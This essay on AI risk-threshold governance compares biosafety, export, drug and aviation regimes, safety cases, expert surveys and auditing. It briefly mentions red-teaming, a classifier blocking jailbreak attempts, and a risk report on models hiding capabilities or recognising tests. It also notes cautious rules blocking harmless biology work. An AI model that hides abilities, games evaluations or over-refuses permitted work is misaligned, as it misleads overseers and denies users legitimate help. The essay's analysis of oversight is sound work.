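American research institutions use biosafety committees to review work with engineered genetic material. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health have long required each committee to have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Members can't take part in approving their own projects. The committee considers the agent, the procedure and the setting, including equipment and staff training. Researchers can begin some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee, but they need its approval before starting riskier ones.

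Because the committee approves a specific procedure, a researcher who wants to change it significantly has to go back for another review. The same rule would suit AI systems, whose abilities depend on elicitation. A reviewer could approve a model for a particular group of users, set of tools and token budget, and review it again if the developer changed any of them. But biosafety committees mostly deal with researchers who describe their plans honestly, and a reviewer of a public AI service can't assume its users will do the same.

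Export officials rely on what the seller knows. Many American goods need no licence for most destinations, but an exporter must apply for one if it knows the buyer will use the goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under US rules, an exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately ignores the facts. The Commerce Department publishes warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

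A seller usually can't track a machine after delivery, while a developer that hosts its own model can keep learning about its customers. But the developer has to judge far more customers than a company that exports a few hundred machines a year, and many will have given it little more than an email address and a payment card.

The table compares these methods. The entries are judgements.

| Method | Features of AI it helps with | Predictability | Time | Expertise |
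|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | No agreed dose, fast replacement, adversaries, dual use | Low when the holder's intention is disputed | Short for chlorine in a shell, long for chlorine in a factory | Inspectors and chemists |
| Eight drug factors | No agreed dose, dual use | Medium: the factors are public but have no weights | Often more than a year, but 30 days in an emergency | Two government departments |
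| Analogue test | Fast replacement, adversaries | Low: a jury may decide after the sale | No wait for a new listing, but possibly a trial for each drug | Chemists and pharmacologists as witnesses |
| Biosafety committee | No agreed dose, elicitation | Medium: committees may disagree | Usually weeks | A committee for each institution |
| End-use control | Dual use and, in part, adversaries | Medium: sellers must interpret warning signs | Little, unless the sale needs a licence | Mostly the seller's |

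Only the biosafety committee does much about elicitation, but it relies more on applicants' honesty than the others do. An AI regulator would therefore need to combine methods, for example by approving a particular setup and then monitoring how customers use it.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon without the extremely rare expertise otherwise needed.

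Anthropic had reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty, about the preceding model ten weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that this decision rested mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic relied on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May.

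Human judgement suits this threshold better than a quiz does, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to replace a rare specialist. But a failed red-team exercise, like any low score, may understate the model's ability, because better methods might have brought out more. Few people have the expertise to run or grade these exercises, and Anthropic needed a new judgement after ten weeks. Specialists may also disagree about whether an idea is good enough to matter. Graders could reduce this problem by scoring plans from the model and from human specialists without knowing which are which.

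Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the new model but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This is a serious limitation for a company that plans to strengthen its safeguards after a concerning test result, but it matters less if the strongest safeguards are already in place.

As in drug scheduling, no single piece of evidence settled the decision. The main difference is that Anthropic chose the evidence, weighed it and decided whether to release the model, whereas under US drug law one department does the scientific evaluation and another issues the order.

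### Safety cases

Engineers often organise evidence of many kinds into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They start with a main claim, for example that a plant's shutdown system will work when needed. They then divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence, such as test results or an analysis of how parts could fail. Reviewers look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false even if the evidence for it were accurate.

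Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure. Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It also lists limitations, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may find errors but is hardly independent.

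Laying out the claims lets an outsider attack the weakest one. It also shows how doubt accumulates. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true and each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all eight are true is only

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

Anthropic's argument is less fragile than this, because some of its claims are about what would limit the harm if another claim proved false. But the report uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" for many of its claims, so readers can't do the calculation themselves.

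Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they call this "safety revisionism". In established practice, society first decides how much risk to accept, analysts turn that decision into a target, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. The paper quotes a version of Google DeepMind's framework in which the company would use a safety case to set the target itself, so it could choose one its system already meets.

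They contrast the vague claims in AI frameworks with safety integrity levels, which grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed. At level 1 it may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of those occasions, and at level 4 on no more than 0.01 per cent. They argue that AI companies promise their models will not cause "catastrophe" but don't define the word or give a rate.

The criticism of circular targets is sound, and a developer could address it by having someone else set the target beforehand. Failure rates are harder to carry over, because engineers calculate them for the conditions a plant is likely to face, while attackers look for the conditions in which a classifier fails. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts to use one reported jailbreak, which would nominally meet level 2, but that rate may be a poor guide to how well the classifier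 will block new attacks.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to AI companies setting their own risk limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave elected governments and regulators to decide whether it is acceptable, but AI companies do both. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute much of this to the argument that the United States must not fall behind China, and point out that American officials set limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

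### Certifying each use

Khlaaf and Myers West want assessors to examine particular uses and settings because they consider safety in general impossible to evaluate. They give the example of aviation, where US regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, doing well on a set of puzzles doesn't qualify a language model to select military targets.

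This proposal is strong for systems with a known operator. A hospital that wanted a model to sort X-rays by urgency could state how many urgent cases the system might miss, test it on past scans and monitor its errors. The assessor would know the prompt, the tools and the users, so uncertainty about elicitation would largely disappear. The assessor also wouldn't need a measure of general capability, because the number of missed cases directly measures harm.

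The usual reply is that a general-purpose model has no bounded set of uses to certify. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. Even if every hospital, bank and army obtained a certificate for its own system, the public chatbot built on the same model would remain open to misuse, because criminals who want help with ransomware won't apply for one.

Aviation suggests a way to combine the approaches. US regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, so a manufacturer can fit an approved engine to several designs, each of which still needs its own certificate. An AI regulator could likewise review a model for dangers common to all its uses, such as help with weapons, and then require separate approval for use in medicine or the military. The comparison is imperfect because an engine has fixed operating limits, while users keep finding new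 ways to use a model.

Replacing models quickly would also make certification by use hard to keep current. If approval of a medical system took six months and its developer released a new model every ten weeks, two newer models would be on sale before a hospital could start using the approved one. The hospital could stay with the approved version if the developer kept it running, but it would give up some improvements, as airlines do when they fly an older, certified design.

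### What experts thought would transfer

The largest published survey on these questions is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), by Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

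| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| A company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should prepare a safety case | 0.97 |
| Other industries' risk thresholds do not apply to AI | 0.82 |
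| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents were more confident about procedures than about numbers. They tended to doubt that other industries' thresholds apply to AI, but supported outside checks and safety cases, which those industries also use. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement.

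People who worked in the private sector were less keen on outside involvement. Their average rating for notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. These averages are consistent with groups as small as 12 and 33 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The researchers also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, three of whom had also publicly listed themselves as survey respondents. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, 26 thought regulators should use them only alongside other kinds of threshold. Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches. One proposed sorting systems by intended use, as Khlaaf and Myers West would.

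Neither exercise shows what experts in general believe, because the organisers chose whom to invite to the survey and respondents to the consultation volunteered. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were the right tool, so their questions may have implied that they were. Some participants raised the issue unprompted. The answers also predate the models and most of the laws of 2025 and 2026.

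The panel at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 brought together nuclear and aviation industry representatives who had worked with older thresholds and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several research groups. The organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants warned against demanding the same standard in every domain, because there is a long record of cybercrime but not of dangers from autonomous AI. They also described every threshold as a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, which a precise probability can conceal.

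That last point weakens a common argument for numbers, that they keep politics out of the decision, because somebody still has to choose between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The account is short and leaves out who held which view and how many agreed, so it is better evidence of what the arguments were than of how much support they had.

### Audits by outsiders

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the audits start in 2028. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

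California began with a disclosure law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe how the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They expect this to produce information that later laws can use. The approach uses the companies' expertise well, but an official who verifies that a company followed its plan has not necessarily established that the plan was adequate.

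*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a more thorough audit would involve and defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

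An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly change models, software and safeguards. A company that releases a model every ten weeks would release about five between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at fixed intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor anything that changes daily. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

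Another difficulty is that a company that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though these restrictions would also apply to them.

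### Who decides, how quickly, and in whose favour

A reviewer with discretion can be lenient. A company that judges its own model wants to sell it, and a government may want its country's companies to stay ahead. Outsiders can see when someone raises a fixed number, but they may not notice when a reviewer accepts slightly weaker evidence than last time.

Drug scheduling makes a scientific opinion binding, which is a useful protection, but the health secretary can only use it to stop the attorney general from controlling a drug, not to force control. AI needs a veto that blocks the removal of safeguards instead. A government could give an outside assessor the power to reject a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold, but not the power to order a release. The developer could then drop a safeguard only if both it and the assessor judged the model to be below the threshold.

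Such a veto could also make reviewers too cautious, because people would blame them for approving a dangerous model but rarely notice the research that a refusal prevented. The 85 per cent cut in Claude Fable 5's biology blocks suggests how much harmless work a cautious rule can stop. Developers and users would need a way to appeal, just as companies can petition to have a drug removed from the schedules.

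Deciding quickly requires a compromise like the one Congress made for emergency drug orders. A small standing panel could decide within a few weeks, on limited evidence, whether a new model needs the stronger safeguards. Its decision would expire unless a fuller review confirmed it, which makes an imperfect decision easier to accept. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while evidence is limited. The panel would need access to the model before release and members who already knew the developer's earlier systems, since ten weeks leaves little time to learn about them.

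If reviewers published their reasons, outsiders could check for a bias towards release across many decisions. Reviewers could also estimate the probability that each model had crossed the threshold, and testers could later retest those models with better methods. If reviewers had given each of twenty models a 10 per cent chance, about two should turn out to have crossed. If eight had, the reviewers were too lenient, even if each decision had looked reasonable at the time.
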